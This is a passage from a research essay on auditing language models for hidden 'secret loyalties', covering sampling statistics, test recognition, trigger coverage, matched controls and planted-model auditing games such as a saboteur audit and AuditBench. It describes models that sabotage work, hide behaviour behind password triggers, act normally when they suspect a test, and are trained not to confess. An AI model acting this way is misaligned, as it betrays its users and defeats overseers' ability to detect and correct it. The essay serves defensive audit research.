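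Survey statisticians describe this loss with an effective sample size. With m conversations from each seed and a correlation of ρ between conversations from the same seed, n conversations are equivalent to about n/[1 + (m − 1)ρ] independent ones. The 2,100 transcripts from 700 seeds in Anthropic's saboteur audit would therefore be equivalent to between 700 and 2,100 independent ones, depending on ρ. If all of them were clean, the upper bound would be between 0.43% (for 700) and 0.14% (for 2,100).

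For a fixed number of conversations, using a new seed each time is at least as likely to reveal a loyal act as reusing seeds, provided the new seeds come from the same pool. But auditors also have reasons to repeat a promising prompt. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five models. One, Llama-3.1-8B, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each once with its most probable wording. After 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, 74% of the requests had produced at least one harmful answer. However, Angell and colleagues had chosen requests that were already likely to elicit the behaviour, whereas an auditor looking for an unknown loyalty often doesn't know which prompts to try 10,000 times.

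If a model recommends the company 52% of the time on average, it might slightly prefer the company on every prompt, or it might always recommend it on 4% of prompts and have no preference on the rest. Running each prompt several times would distinguish these patterns, and the second would be much easier to investigate.

### Tests that differ from use

A loyalty's activation rate depends on the distribution of conversations. If an auditor samples general requests and the loyalty acts only in conversations about sanctions on North Korea, the auditor's upper bound on the rate applies only to that mix of requests. The bound could be far too low for a diplomat who asks about sanctions every day.

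An auditor who suspects that a particular topic triggers the loyalty can get a tighter bound by sampling that topic heavily. If the topic makes up 0.01% of ordinary traffic, 299 clean conversations about it bound the loyalty's activation rate on that topic at 1%, so at most about one in a million of all conversations would contain a loyal act on it. Reaching the same bound by sampling ordinary traffic would take about 3 million conversations. Targeted sampling helps only if the auditor guesses the right topic, and the result doesn't bound the rate of loyal acts on other topics.

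Developers can also test a model on real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI took conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. They analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four deployments. Their forecasts of how often models would misbehave were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates they measured after release.

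One forecast was much less accurate. Williams and colleagues expected GPT-5.4 to pass off calculations in its browser tool as searches in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations, but the measured rate was 35.2. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, which more samples wouldn't fix.

They also predicted that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would appear in ChatGPT at a rate of about 0.003% or more, and their audit of GPT-5.4's traffic after release found none. By the rule of three, excluding a rate that low requires about 100,000 clean conversations and an audit that would recognise the behaviour. Their evidence on that point comes from one fairly common behaviour, the calculator trick, which their method would have caught before release.

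The ChatGPT data left out enterprise customers, developers using OpenAI's API, the coding agent Codex and conversations with attached files. A loyalty that sabotages the code of American federal contractors would act mostly in that kind of traffic. Williams and colleagues separately studied about 120,000 Codex sessions, but those came from OpenAI's own employees.

If a loyalty needs a password that never appears in the test conversations, its activation rate in the test is zero. The chance of seeing no activations in n conversations is then (1 − 0)^n, which equals 1 however large n is. The rule of three still gives a correct bound on the activation rate for the distribution the auditor sampled, but that bound doesn't cover conversations where someone types the password.

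### Models that recognise tests

A model with a hidden loyalty can also produce zero detections without a password if it can recognize tests and behaves normally in conversations that look like them.

To measure how easily a model can make this distinction, Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 whole conversations and asked whether each was an evaluation or ordinary use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of conversations from each type of traditional evaluation as evaluations, but only 5.38% of conversations from real use. Its reasoning suggested that it relied largely on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions.

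A loyal model with this ability could stay inactive whenever it suspected a test and still miss only about 5% of its opportunities to act in real use. Suppose it would otherwise act in 1% of conversations but holds back in 98.9% of the auditor's test conversations. Its activation rate in the audit would be about 0.011%. To have a 95% chance of catching it, the auditor would need about 27,000 conversations instead of 299, and no number would be enough if the model recognised every test.

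This is close to a worst case because Williams and colleagues asked directly, in a separate session, and GPT-5.2 could see the whole conversation before it answered. A model in the middle of a task might not consider the question, or might consider it too late. They also found that in alignment evaluations, GPT-5.2 stated in its reasoning that someone was testing its alignment in 1.2% to 26.8% of responses, compared with 0.018% in real use. But a model can suspect a test without writing so, and these percentages therefore don't establish how often a loyal model would hold back.

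Replaying real conversations reduces the problem considerably. Williams and colleagues found that, on all three of their measures, rates of test recognition in simulated deployments were within a factor of 2.6 of those in production. An auditor can use the same measures to judge how strong the evidence from a clean run is. If the model can easily distinguish the test conversations from real ones, the auditor shouldn't treat a rate of zero in testing as an estimate of the rate in use.

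### Estimating rates too low to sample

Direct sampling soon becomes impractical as a behaviour gets rarer. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that tight bounds on the failure rate of a very reliable model require prohibitively many responses. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate rates without waiting for the behaviour to appear by chance.

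Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from near misses in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They estimate each query's elicitation probability q, the chance that a response to it shows the behaviour. The estimate can distinguish a query that nearly elicits the behaviour from one that doesn't come close, even if neither has produced it yet. They convert each q to a score, −ln(−ln q), and plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. The points tend to fall on a straight line, which can be extended to predict the highest score in a much larger set of queries.

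Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models with requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. They assumed that the test queries and the later ones came from the same distribution.

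Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, show how the forecast can fail even then. A dangerous kind of input may be common enough to appear in deployment but too rare to appear in a much smaller test set. The fitted line then describes only the other inputs, and the forecast can be far too low. They also forecast how likely responses to real user prompts marked as toxic were to begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested.

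They address this by fine-tuning the model until its worst failures become easier to forecast, which reduced the squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in their two main experiments. That wouldn't help much if a password triggers the loyalty, because the model couldn't learn anything about the password's effect unless the training inputs included it.

The auditor can also use importance sampling, which means sampling from a modified distribution in which the behaviour is more common, then giving each instance less weight to correct for the change. An instance that is 1,000 times more likely under the modified distribution counts as a thousandth of an instance. Angell and colleagues apply this to a model's answers to a given query, altering the model's activations to make harmful answers more likely. They needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling, and could estimate probabilities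 of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers. But if the query doesn't contain the password, a correct estimate for that query will be close to zero.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) varies the inputs instead. Wu and Hilton estimated how often a random input would make a particular token the most likely output of tiny language models with one, two and four layers. They used about 4.3 billion samples for each model and type of input to establish the true probabilities, which ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times.

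Importance sampling gave the best estimates, but it has to find inputs that produce the token. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) points out that for the rarest tokens, it often finds none and returns an estimate of zero. That zero is no more reassuring than a zero from direct sampling. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues for methods that don't depend on finding a bad input, since there may be too many possible inputs to search thoroughly.

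Wu and Hilton tried one such method. It splits each of the model's internal activations into two uncorrelated parts and recombines parts from different inputs, which turns n observed activations into n² artificial ones. It did worse than importance sampling but better than random sampling.

Parulekar and Liu's own method also works on activations. It breaks one very unlikely event into a series of more likely steps. For example, twenty steps that each have a probability of one half multiply to about one in a million. This method was less biased than the recombination method on two of the three small models and nearly tied with it on the third. The recombination method tended to overestimate the probability, which may be the safer error when a missed failure would be catastrophic. But both methods start from activations on ordinary inputs, and a password could produce activations unlike any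 of those.

Reichherzer and colleagues use the difference between two versions of a model. In the secret-token example, they reverse the changes that fine-tuning made to the model's word probabilities and exaggerate the reversal until failures become common. They then count the failures and extrapolate back to estimate how often the real model fails. In 37 of 41 tests, the estimate was within a factor of three of a direct count, and it used at most about 1,000 checked responses for each exaggerated model.

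A developer who suspected that a particular training run had installed a loyalty could try exaggerating that run's changes in a similar way. The developer would need the model from before and after the run, a prompt that gives the model an opportunity to act on the loyalty, and a rule for recognising when it does. Exaggeration could also bring out the wrong behaviour. In one of Reichherzer and colleagues' tests, the exaggerated model rarely wrote the programs that accounted for the real model's failures, and the estimate was about eight times too low. A commenter on *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, which describes a related method, gives the example of an exaggerated model that says "numbskull" more often but not "buffoon". Exaggerating a loyal model might similarly produce more open praise for the principal without increasing the number of hidden bugs.

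These methods seem best suited to loyalties that become gradually more likely to act as a conversation gets closer to the principal's interests, because an auditor could then learn from prompts that almost activate the loyalty. If the trigger is a password, a prompt with nine of its ten characters right may be no more likely to activate the loyalty than an unrelated prompt. Whoever installs the loyalty can also make it activate more abruptly. Counterexamples like those in Lamerton and Roger's training data would remove many of the near misses that extrapolation relies on.

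Even a perfect estimate of how often random inputs activate the loyalty could mislead an auditor. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. It is practically impossible to find an input that produces a chosen hash, but the probability that a random input does so is easy to estimate and extremely small. If a loyalty activated only on an input with a certain hash, an auditor could correctly conclude that ordinary users would almost never activate it, but an attacker who knew such an input could still do so at will.

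## Coverage of possible principals, activation conditions and actions

An audit's coverage is the range of possible principals, activation conditions, actions and installations that it could have detected. Coverage depends on which conversations the auditor runs, unlike statistical power, which depends on how many. If none of the auditor's prompts can activate a loyalty, running each of them another thousand times won't reveal it.

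To see how coverage limits sensitivity, divide the loyalties worth worrying about into kinds. Let wᵢ be the share that belongs to kind i, and pᵢ the activation rate of that kind in the audit's n conversations. If the auditor recognises every loyal act, the overall sensitivity is

S = Σ wᵢ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)^n]

As n grows, the expression in brackets approaches 1 for every kind that the prompts can activate and stays at 0 for the others. Sensitivity therefore can't exceed the combined share of the kinds they can activate. If that share is 30%, a negative result would have a likelihood ratio of 0.7 even with unlimited conversations and no false alarms, which would lower a prior of 2% only to 1.4%.

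### Five levels of knowledge

Lamerton and Roger measured how an auditor's prior knowledge affects detection. They used Qwen-2.5-Instruct, a family of openly available chat models, at three sizes (1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters). Each loyal model encourages users toward extreme and harmful acts if the user voices extreme views and the acts would benefit one particular politician. A fourth model, also with 7 billion parameters, was trained without counterexamples. The models activated in around 70% of held-out conversations, which were similar to the training conversations but not used in training.

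Lamerton and Roger then audited the models at five knowledge levels. The static part of the audit used five techniques with fixed prompts. They asked the model directly about its loyalty, or wrote the beginning of either its answer or what looked like its private notes. They also dropped the chat format and let the model continue a sentence about the assistant's secret loyalty, or gave it one user message and let it write both sides of the conversation from there. Each technique produced 30 completions per model at each knowledge level. Because models questioned this way often invent hidden agendas, a completion counted as a detection only if it revealed the right politician, activation condition and behaviour.

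Added up over the four models, the results were:

| Level | What the auditor knows | Detections in 600 completions | Highest rate for one technique on one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | Models can have secret loyalties | 0 | 0% |
| 3 | The activation condition | 0 | 0% |
| 4 | The principal | 29 (4.8%) | 17% |
| 5 | The principal and the activation condition | 62 (10%) | 33% |

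The original Qwen models, without the loyalty training, produced no detections at any level.

Lamerton and Roger also ran Petri 20 times per model and level. Petri's scores for concerning behaviour barely differed between the loyal models and the originals at levels 1 to 4, and separated only at level 5, which Lamerton and Roger call unrealistic because the auditor already knows everything. When they read the level 5 transcripts by hand, they found loyal behaviour in 40% of runs with the smallest loyal model, 50% with the middle one, 40% with the largest, and 70% with the one trained without counterexamples.

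Some of the original models also gave loyal-looking answers at level 5, and the smallest of them did so more often than its loyal counterpart. The loyal behaviour is helping an angry user with something harmful, which a weak model may do for anyone.

### What the zeros at level 3 show

If the 1,800 completions at levels 1 to 3 are treated as independent samples, they put an upper bound of about 0.17% on the rate at which these prompts reveal the loyalty. In the same models, the loyalty activates in around 70% of conversations that meet its two conditions, an extremist user and a mention of a specific politician. The two figures are compatible because an auditor at level 3 doesn't know which politician to name, so the prompts could not activate the loyalty unless the model brought up the name itself.

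By the same reasoning, level 4 should also have produced nothing, since the auditor knows the politician but not the condition. One transcript from the largest model suggests why it produced something. The auditor told the model that it knew who the model's target was and let the model write both sides of the conversation. The model supplied the missing condition itself by writing a user who demanded concrete plans, and then gave that user operational guidance. A model may get from a politician's name to extremism more easily than from extremism to one name among hundreds.

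Most of the static prompts also ask the model to describe its loyalty, but it was trained to act loyally, which it could do without being able to describe the loyalty. The zeros at level 3 are therefore good evidence that requests for a confession don't work without the principal's name, but weak evidence of what an auditor with level 3 knowledge could achieve. That auditor could play an extremist supporter of one politician after another. Trying 200 politicians in 20 conversations each would take 4,000 conversations, and the 20 with the right politician would resemble Petri's runs at level 5, where the loyal models activated 40% to 70% of the time. Petri could try names at level 3, but it had only 20 runs per model to find the right one.

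### A condition narrower than its description

Even an auditor who knows the principal and the condition may fail to trigger the loyalty. Lamerton and Roger trained three more 7-billion-parameter models on data diluted with ordinary conversations, leaving 12.5%, 6.25% or 3.125% of the conversations loyal. The loyalty activated in 61.5%, 64.5% and 55.5% of 200 evaluation conversations, not much less often than in the main models. But in 100 Petri audits of each model, 20 at every knowledge level, it activated 0, 3 and 0 times.

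All three activations came at level 5, so Petri succeeded in 3 of the 60 runs in which it had full information. If its conversations had activated the third model as often as the evaluation conversations did, the chance of seeing no activations in 20 runs would have been about one in ten million. Petri's conversations must therefore have lacked something that the evaluation conversations had. Lamerton and Roger suggest that the training produced an especially narrow behaviour. It might depend on the user's phrasing or on how the conversation builds up, neither of which is in their description of the condition.

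An auditor who writes "angry supporter of politician A" into a seed prompt may therefore not have covered that condition. Testing the prompt on a model with a planted loyalty helps, but the result may not carry over even to a very similar model. The main 7-billion-parameter model activated in half of its level 5 runs, but the models trained on diluted data activated in 0% to 15% of theirs, despite having the same principal and stated condition.

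It is also unclear how serious these misses are. If Petri's imitation of an angry supporter doesn't activate the loyalty, a real angry supporter might not either. In that case, the activation rate of around 60% overstates the danger, and Petri's zeros are closer to the truth. Only tests on real conversations could settle this. Lamerton and Roger expect that a well-resourced attacker with better data could make the loyalty activate more reliably outside the training conversations. That would make the loyalty more dangerous, but probably also easier to find for an auditor who knew the principal and condition.

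### Whether auditors can list the principals

Several authors argue that auditors can list the possible principals, even though nobody can list all possible triggers. Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues call the existence of a specific principal a "tractable defensive foothold" in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*. Kwon reasons in *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* that only a limited number of actors could plausibly have a model trained to serve them: states, large corporations, powerful individuals, terrorist organisations and AI companies. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* describes even a list of 2,000 names as tractably small and concludes that "you just enumerate and test".

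An auditor with a list of candidate principals can run tests that would otherwise be impossible. *How do secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations* suggests several. The auditor could make the same harmful request in the name of each candidate and see whether the model complies unusually often for one of them. Or the auditor could prompt the model with "my secret loyalty is to" and compare the probabilities of different names. White-box tools could show whether descriptions of one candidate produce activations associated with deference. According to the essay, a competent attacker would have trained the model to pass such obvious tests, but the narrower search should still be easier.

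The list of principals tested may be incomplete. A principal can be a role, such as the president of the United States, and a test that names the current president might miss a loyalty to the office. *How do secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations* includes the staff of AI companies among possible principals, and most of them are unknown to the public. Obscure principals are probably harder to serve. A commenter on Kwon's post points out that a model already knows what the Chinese Communist Party wants, but would need extra training to serve an invented union of pipefitters. A list of well-known actors may therefore cover many of the loyalties that are easiest to install, but it would miss an attacker who hides behind a small supplier and trains the model to recommend that supplier's products.

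A loyalty may also extend to a category of people. The model that Lamerton and Roger trained without counterexamples activated in 77% of conversations in which an extremist supported the principal, a politician, but also in 19% of those in which the extremist supported someone else. (Their judge overcounted in the latter conversations, and they think 13% is closer to the truth.) The latter rate varied from 9 of 17 conversations for one politician to 0 of 11 for another, and tended to be highest for those who resembled the principal politically. The model also activated in 39% of conversations with extremists who opposed the principal. An auditor who tested names one by one could detect this loyalty but attribute it to the wrong politician, which is better than missing it but might lead investigators to the wrong attacker.

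A more serious difficulty is that an auditor can know the principal's name and still not know what to type. In Banerjee and Aarne's example, a coding agent serves Chinese intelligence by adding bugs to code that looks American. The auditor would have to think of giving the agent a federal contractor's code and then check the result for vulnerabilities. Mentioning China in the prompt would not activate the loyalty, and looking for praise of Chinese officials would not reveal it. *How do secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations* describes three forms a loyalty could take: promoting the principal's interests, working harder or dropping restrictions when a task comes from the principal, and thinking too highly of the principal. A questionnaire about attitudes might detect the third but would miss a model that holds ordinary opinions and obeys one person's harmful requests.

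If a loyalty activates only when the prompt contains a password, testing every name on the list will not reveal it, even if the right name is there. There are about 8 × 10^17 strings of ten letters and digits, far too many to try. Kwon accepts that the situation is less favourable for auditors in such cases, but notes that audits during deployment would help, since someone may use the password then. Forethought calls these loyalties very hard for audits to catch. It proposes contests between attackers and auditors, in which auditors might need extra advantages to win, such as permission to test for one named principal (President Macron, for example).

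However, a model trained to respond to a password can also respond without it. For comparison, Lamerton and Roger trained an ordinary backdoor in which a fixed sentence makes the model say that it loves the politician. At one stage of training, the model also said so on 21% of the test inputs that lacked the sentence, and later on 1%. If 1% of ordinary conversations triggered a response meant for a password, a few hundred conversations would probably expose it, provided the response was as conspicuous as a declaration of love.

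*How do secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations* mentions that the model may also recognise its principal from answers that only the principal could give, or from characteristic features of the principal's writing. An auditor could try to impersonate the principal, which seems feasible if the model relies on the writing style of a chief executive who publishes a lot, but not if it relies on a secret.

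The list of principals therefore makes one part of the search finite but leaves the conditions and actions open-ended. It is most useful for detecting loyalties that show when the principal's name or interests come up. Each check also takes a lot of work, as Kwon acknowledges. An auditor can test a suspected trigger by entering it and reading the output, but testing for loyalty to one government takes many conversations in varied settings and a way to distinguish favouritism from chance.

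### The cost of a sweep

Lamerton and Roger suggest that an auditor could check every combination of a plausible principal and a plausible activation condition. For example, 200 principals and 50 conditions would give 10,000 combinations, and running 20 conversations for each would take 200,000 conversations. They consider brute-force search prohibitive even for a moderately broad set of candidates. A large developer might disagree, since Williams and colleagues at OpenAI analysed 1.3 million conversations. However, a Petri run with many turns costs more than the single replies they generated.

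The sweep grows quickly as an auditor adds dimensions such as the type of task. The auditor can look for several actions in the same transcript, but the model can sabotage code only if it has code to write, and can slant policy advice only if someone asks for advice. Ten such settings would bring the total to 2 million conversations. Lamerton and Roger therefore think a practical audit would have to put the most plausible principals first and drop conditions that closely resemble others.

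An auditor can test the right cell and still miss the loyalty. If the loyalty activates in 40% of the cell's conversations, as it did in the largest loyal model at level 5, the chance that none of the 20 conversations shows it is 0.6^20, or about 0.004%. If it activates in 3%, the chance is 0.97^20, or 54%. Running 100 conversations per cell would reduce that 54% to about 5%, but the sweep would take a million conversations.

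With a false alarm rate of 1% per cell, a clean model would set off about 100 alarms in 10,000 cells, and a real loyalty confined to one cell would add one more. Even 1% is hard to achieve if a single loyal-looking answer raises an alarm, because a clean model would have to give such answers in no more than about one conversation in 2,000. Lamerton and Roger's smallest original model gave them in 14 of 20 conversations.

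An auditor who expects some loyal-looking answers from clean models has to set a higher threshold. If clean models give such answers in 10% of conversations, reporting a cell only when at least six of its 20 conversations contain one produces a false alarm rate of about 1.1%. With that threshold, the auditor would miss a loyalty that activates in 40% of conversations 13% of the time, instead of almost never. A loyalty that activates in 15% of conversations, like that of the second of the models trained on diluted data at level 5, would be missed 93% of the time.

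Correcting for the number of tests reduces the chance of detection much more. To keep the chance of any false alarm in the sweep below 5%, the auditor would have to limit the false alarm rate in each of the 10,000 cells to five in a million. That raises the threshold to 11 loyal-looking answers in 20 and lowers the chance of catching the 40% loyalty from 87% to 13%.

Testing in two rounds recovers most of this loss. The auditor keeps the threshold of six and runs 40 new conversations in each cell that reaches it. For a clean model, that would be about 110 cells and 4,500 extra conversations. If the auditor then flags only cells with at least 12 loyal-looking answers in the 40 new conversations, the chance of any false alarm in the whole sweep is about 4%, and the chance of catching the 40% loyalty is about 81%. These figures hold only if clean models give loyal-looking answers at the same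 rate in every cell, which they almost certainly don't. A prompt that makes a clean model misbehave half the time would usually reach both thresholds and cause a false alarm.

### Matched controls

To check whether a loyalty or just a provocative prompt caused the response, the auditor can repeat the prompt with another politician's name. If the model encourages violence whichever politician is named, it is unsafe but has shown no particular loyalty. The auditor can also keep the name and remove the suspected condition, for example by making the user disappointed instead of extreme. A model with a narrow loyalty should favour the principal much more when the name and the condition are both present than when either is missing.

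Lamerton and Roger tried this at level 5 on the middle model, replacing its principal with each of four other politicians. Over 20 Petri runs per politician, the principal stood out on three of Petri's four scores. With the static techniques, they detected the loyalty in 18% of 50 completions for the principal and in 4% to 8% for the others. The closest alternative had four detections to the principal's nine, a gap of about 1.5 standard errors, which could easily be chance. The fact that all four alternatives came out lower is more convincing. When they repeated the Petri comparison at level 4, the model activated too rarely for its real principal to stand out.

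In these tests, the auditors already knew which principal to compare with the others. In a full sweep, each principal can be compared with the other 199 under the same condition, so the controls require no extra testing. The auditor could then look for a name whose rate is far above the rest, whatever the usual rate for that prompt is.

A good control should resemble the principal, because models treat real politicians differently for reasons other than loyalty, such as how much violence their supporters have committed or how often they appear in the news. But if the loyalty extends to similar people, a similar control will activate it too. In the model without counterexamples, the most similar control activated the loyalty in about half of its conversations, compared with 77% for the principal. By the usual formula, an auditor would need nearly 60 conversations in each arm to have 80% power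 to detect that difference, whereas a handful would be enough with a control who never activates the loyalty. It is therefore safer to use several controls that vary in their similarity to the principal and to consider their results together.

A control also covers only the behaviour that the auditor compares. If a model praises two governments equally but inserts bugs only into code written for one of them, a matched comparison of its political answers will show no difference.

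### Inspecting the training data instead

Someone who inspects the training data doesn't need to guess the principal or the condition. Lamerton and Roger had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, rate samples of 100 transcripts from the three diluted mixes. When loyal conversations made up 12.5% of the mix, the highest concentration of the three, five of the seven transcripts with the top rating for concern were loyal. At 6.25%, three of five were loyal, and at 3.125%, one of three was.

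These counts are too small to show precisely how well the method works. For one success in three, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 79%. The samples should have contained about 12, 6 and 3 loyal conversations, so roughly a third to a half of them received the top rating. The method still did far better than the static audits of the same models, which found nothing until Lamerton and Roger disclosed the principal. Lamerton and Roger argue that even one such transcript would be enough to start an investigation, because there is no innocent reason for post-training data to show an assistant helping to plan political violence. The auditor would also learn from the transcript who the principal is and when the loyalty activates, and so could go straight to level 5.

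The method would work less well on a large data set in which loyal conversations are very rare. In each sample, two ordinary transcripts, or about 2% of them, also got the top rating. At that rate, a million transcripts would produce about 20,000 false leads. If the million included 100 loyal conversations and 40 of them got the top rating, a reviewer would have to read about 500 flagged transcripts for each loyal one. Lamerton and Roger suggest that a better prompt for the rating model might reduce the false leads.

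An inspection of the training data that finds nothing is evidence against loyalties to any principal, with any activation condition, as long as the loyalty would have come from that data and the relevant transcripts would look suspicious. Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues warn in *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* that inspecting content is not enough, because an attacker can make training data look innocent.

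### What clearing one principal shows about another

The less precisely a model distinguishes between politicians, the more a negative result for one is evidence about the others. Apart from the model without counterexamples, Lamerton and Roger's loyal models had at most one activation for a wrong politician in total. An auditor who tested them thoroughly with every politician except the principal would almost certainly have found nothing, so those negative results would be almost no evidence about loyalty to the principal. For the model without counterexamples, a negative result for the politician most similar to the principal would have been fairly strong evidence that it had no loyalty of that broad kind to the principal either. The auditor of an unknown model doesn't know how precise a hidden loyalty would be, and an attacker who wants to avoid discovery has a reason to make it precise.

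An auditor who tests only some of the candidate principals should lower the probability of a hidden loyalty only for those tested. If 25 principals each have a 0.1% chance of being served by the model, the total is 2.5%. If tests with 95% sensitivity find no loyalty to ten of them, the combined probability for those ten falls from 1% to 0.05%. The other fifteen still account for 1.5%, so the total falls only to about 1.6%.

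A negative result for some candidate principals can increase suspicion of the others. Suppose investigators have proof that someone installed a loyalty but don't know to whom, and 25 candidates are equally likely, so each has a 4% probability. If the same tests of ten candidates come back clean, the probability for each of the remaining fifteen rises to about 6.5%.

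## Detection rates measured on planted loyalties

When researchers use planted loyalties to estimate an audit's sensitivity, the auditor must not know what they planted, because hints change the result so much. Lamerton and Roger, for instance, got no detections from their fixed prompts until the auditor knew who the principal was.

Some of the models should also be clean, and the auditor shouldn't know which. Otherwise an auditor who accuses every model would appear to have perfect sensitivity. Clean models also show whether an apparent confession is evidence of hidden behaviour. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained five small models that each misbehave only when the system prompt suggests that nobody reviews the answers. One of them stops warning users about obvious dangers. Each had a control trained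 to behave well whatever the system prompt. They then tried ten ways to get the models to reveal the hidden behaviour, such as writing the start of a confession and letting the model finish it, and sampled 100 completions per model for each method. The controls "revealed" the behaviour about as often as the models that had it. An auditor who tried these methods only on the misbehaving models could easily have counted the confessions as detections.

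### Blind auditing games

In the blind auditing game from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), four teams investigated a model without knowing its objective. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues had trained the model to exploit errors in the reward model that scores answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only send the model prompts, did not. The difference may be due to access, but a single failure could also reflect the team's skill or luck.

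A human team can play such a game only once per model, because afterwards the team knows the answer. This makes it hard to collect enough games for a reliable detection rate.

Anthropic has used the same format to test the audit it runs before releasing a model. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of an internal Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's own work, for example by deleting data or breaking code. They used two benign models as controls. Like loyal models, the saboteurs had an activation condition, since they mostly behaved normally on work unrelated to Anthropic. Their sabotage isn't a loyalty, though, because it harms one company without necessarily serving anyone.

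To make the training data, Treutlein and colleagues instructed a model to sabotage Anthropic and had it plan in a private scratchpad before answering. They then deleted the instructions and the scratchpad and trained the saboteurs on what was left. They trained two saboteurs on data from a model told to be subtle, and the third on data from a model told to do as much damage as possible. They also trained one of the first two on invented documents that described the model's sabotage and a motive for it. Even the instructions to be subtle produced some blatant sabotage, and none of the three models learned to hide from auditors, which is why Treutlein and colleagues call them overt.

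The automated tool Petri then audited all five models with the settings Anthropic uses for a real release. A researcher who does this job in Anthropic's real audits had two hours to review the results and decide which models were saboteurs. He classified all five correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model. He did so although he had also found some worrying behaviour in the benign models, including a clearly false report that one of them filed while acting as a monitor.

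Without the researcher, the audit would have identified only one saboteur, the one trained to do as much damage as possible. Its average scores for misbehaviour were clearly higher than those of the benign models, and Petri's overall report included examples of its sabotage. The average scores of the other two didn't stand out, and the overall reports didn't flag them, even though some of their transcripts contained explicit statements of intent to sabotage. The researcher found these by reading the transcripts with the highest scores for concerning or bizarre behaviour.

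Treutlein and colleagues note that the automated audit would have succeeded on its own if they had compared the saboteurs with the production version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which misbehaves much less. But the two benign models also scored worse than the production version, so that comparison would have made all five models look suspicious. The audit needed controls that had been through similar training, and an auditor of a finished commercial model may not have such controls.

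### What three catches out of three establish

Three catches in three attempts is a sample sensitivity of 100%, but an audit with a much lower true sensitivity could also catch all three. If the true sensitivity is s, the chance of three catches is s³. Setting s³ equal to 0.05 gives a 95% lower bound of 0.05^(1/3), or about 37%. After n catches and no misses, the bound is 0.05^(1/n).

The table shows how the bound rises with the number of planted models. The last two columns assume that sensitivity is at its lower bound, the audit has no false alarms and the prior is 2%.

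| Planted models, all caught | Lower bound on sensitivity | Likelihood ratio of a negative result | Probability of a loyalty after a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37% | 0.63 | 1.3% |
| 5 | 55% | 0.45 | 0.91% |
| 14 | 81% | 0.19 | 0.39% |
| 29 | 90% | 0.10 | 0.20% |
| 59 | 95% | 0.05 | 0.10% |

To establish a sensitivity of at least 90%, an auditor needs to test 29 models with planted loyalties if the audit misses none, or 46 if it misses one. Because sensitivity varies so much between kinds of loyalty, the auditor would need that many models for each kind.

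Testing two benign models gives even less information about the false alarm rate. An audit that wrongly flags 78% of clean models would pass both of them 5% of the time. If the sensitivity were 37% and the false alarm rate 78%, the likelihood ratio of a negative result would be about 2.9, so passing the audit would be evidence that a model has a hidden loyalty.

Suppose someone starts out treating every sensitivity from 0% to 100% as equally likely, and does the same for the false alarm rate. After the audit catches three out of three saboteurs and raises no false alarms on two clean models, their average estimates would be 80% for sensitivity and 25% for the false alarm rate. With those figures, an audit that finds nothing has a likelihood ratio of 0.27, which would lower a 2% prior to about 0.5%. That is useful evidence against an overt saboteur, but it depends heavily on the starting assumption.

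The automated audit's result is also imprecise. One catch in three is compatible with a sensitivity anywhere from about 6% to 79%, so it doesn't establish how much the human added. Treutlein and colleagues have better evidence of the human's contribution because they know why the agent failed. The incriminating transcripts existed, but the overall report left them out.

### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to collect many more results than human games allow. They planted each of 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, in two ways. In the first, a version of Claude acted out the behaviour in conversations, and they trained Llama on a mix of these transcripts and ordinary ones, 6,000 in total per behaviour. In the second, they trained Llama on 40,000 synthetic documents per behaviour, which describe researchers discovering the behaviour in a fictional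 model called PRISM-4. Llama also goes by that name in the audit.

They also trained the models against confessing in two ways. One was supervised fine-tuning on conversations from which another model had removed any admission. The other, KTO, also used the original confessions as examples of what not to do. With two ways of planting each behaviour and two ways of preventing confession, there were four models per behaviour and 56 in total. Without this training, models that had learned the behaviour from transcripts confessed on about 9% of test prompts, and those that had learned it from documents confessed on about 51%. KTO reduced these rates to about 1% and 2%.

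An investigator model then audited each target 16 times with each set of tools. It named the planted behaviour in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone and in 58.0% with the best additional tool.

The most effective tools use a second model to write a varied batch of 20 or 100 scenarios, and the target responds to each. One tool has the target write the user's side of a conversation. Models that flatter Anthropic researchers and treat everyone else normally tend to write users who say they work at Anthropic. The investigator can then claim that affiliation itself and compare the answers with those given to staff of other companies. With this tool, it found the flattery in 15 of 16 runs on one of these models and 14 of 16 on another, but it rarely did so through conversation alone. A model with a hidden loyalty might reveal the loyalty's activation condition in the same way.

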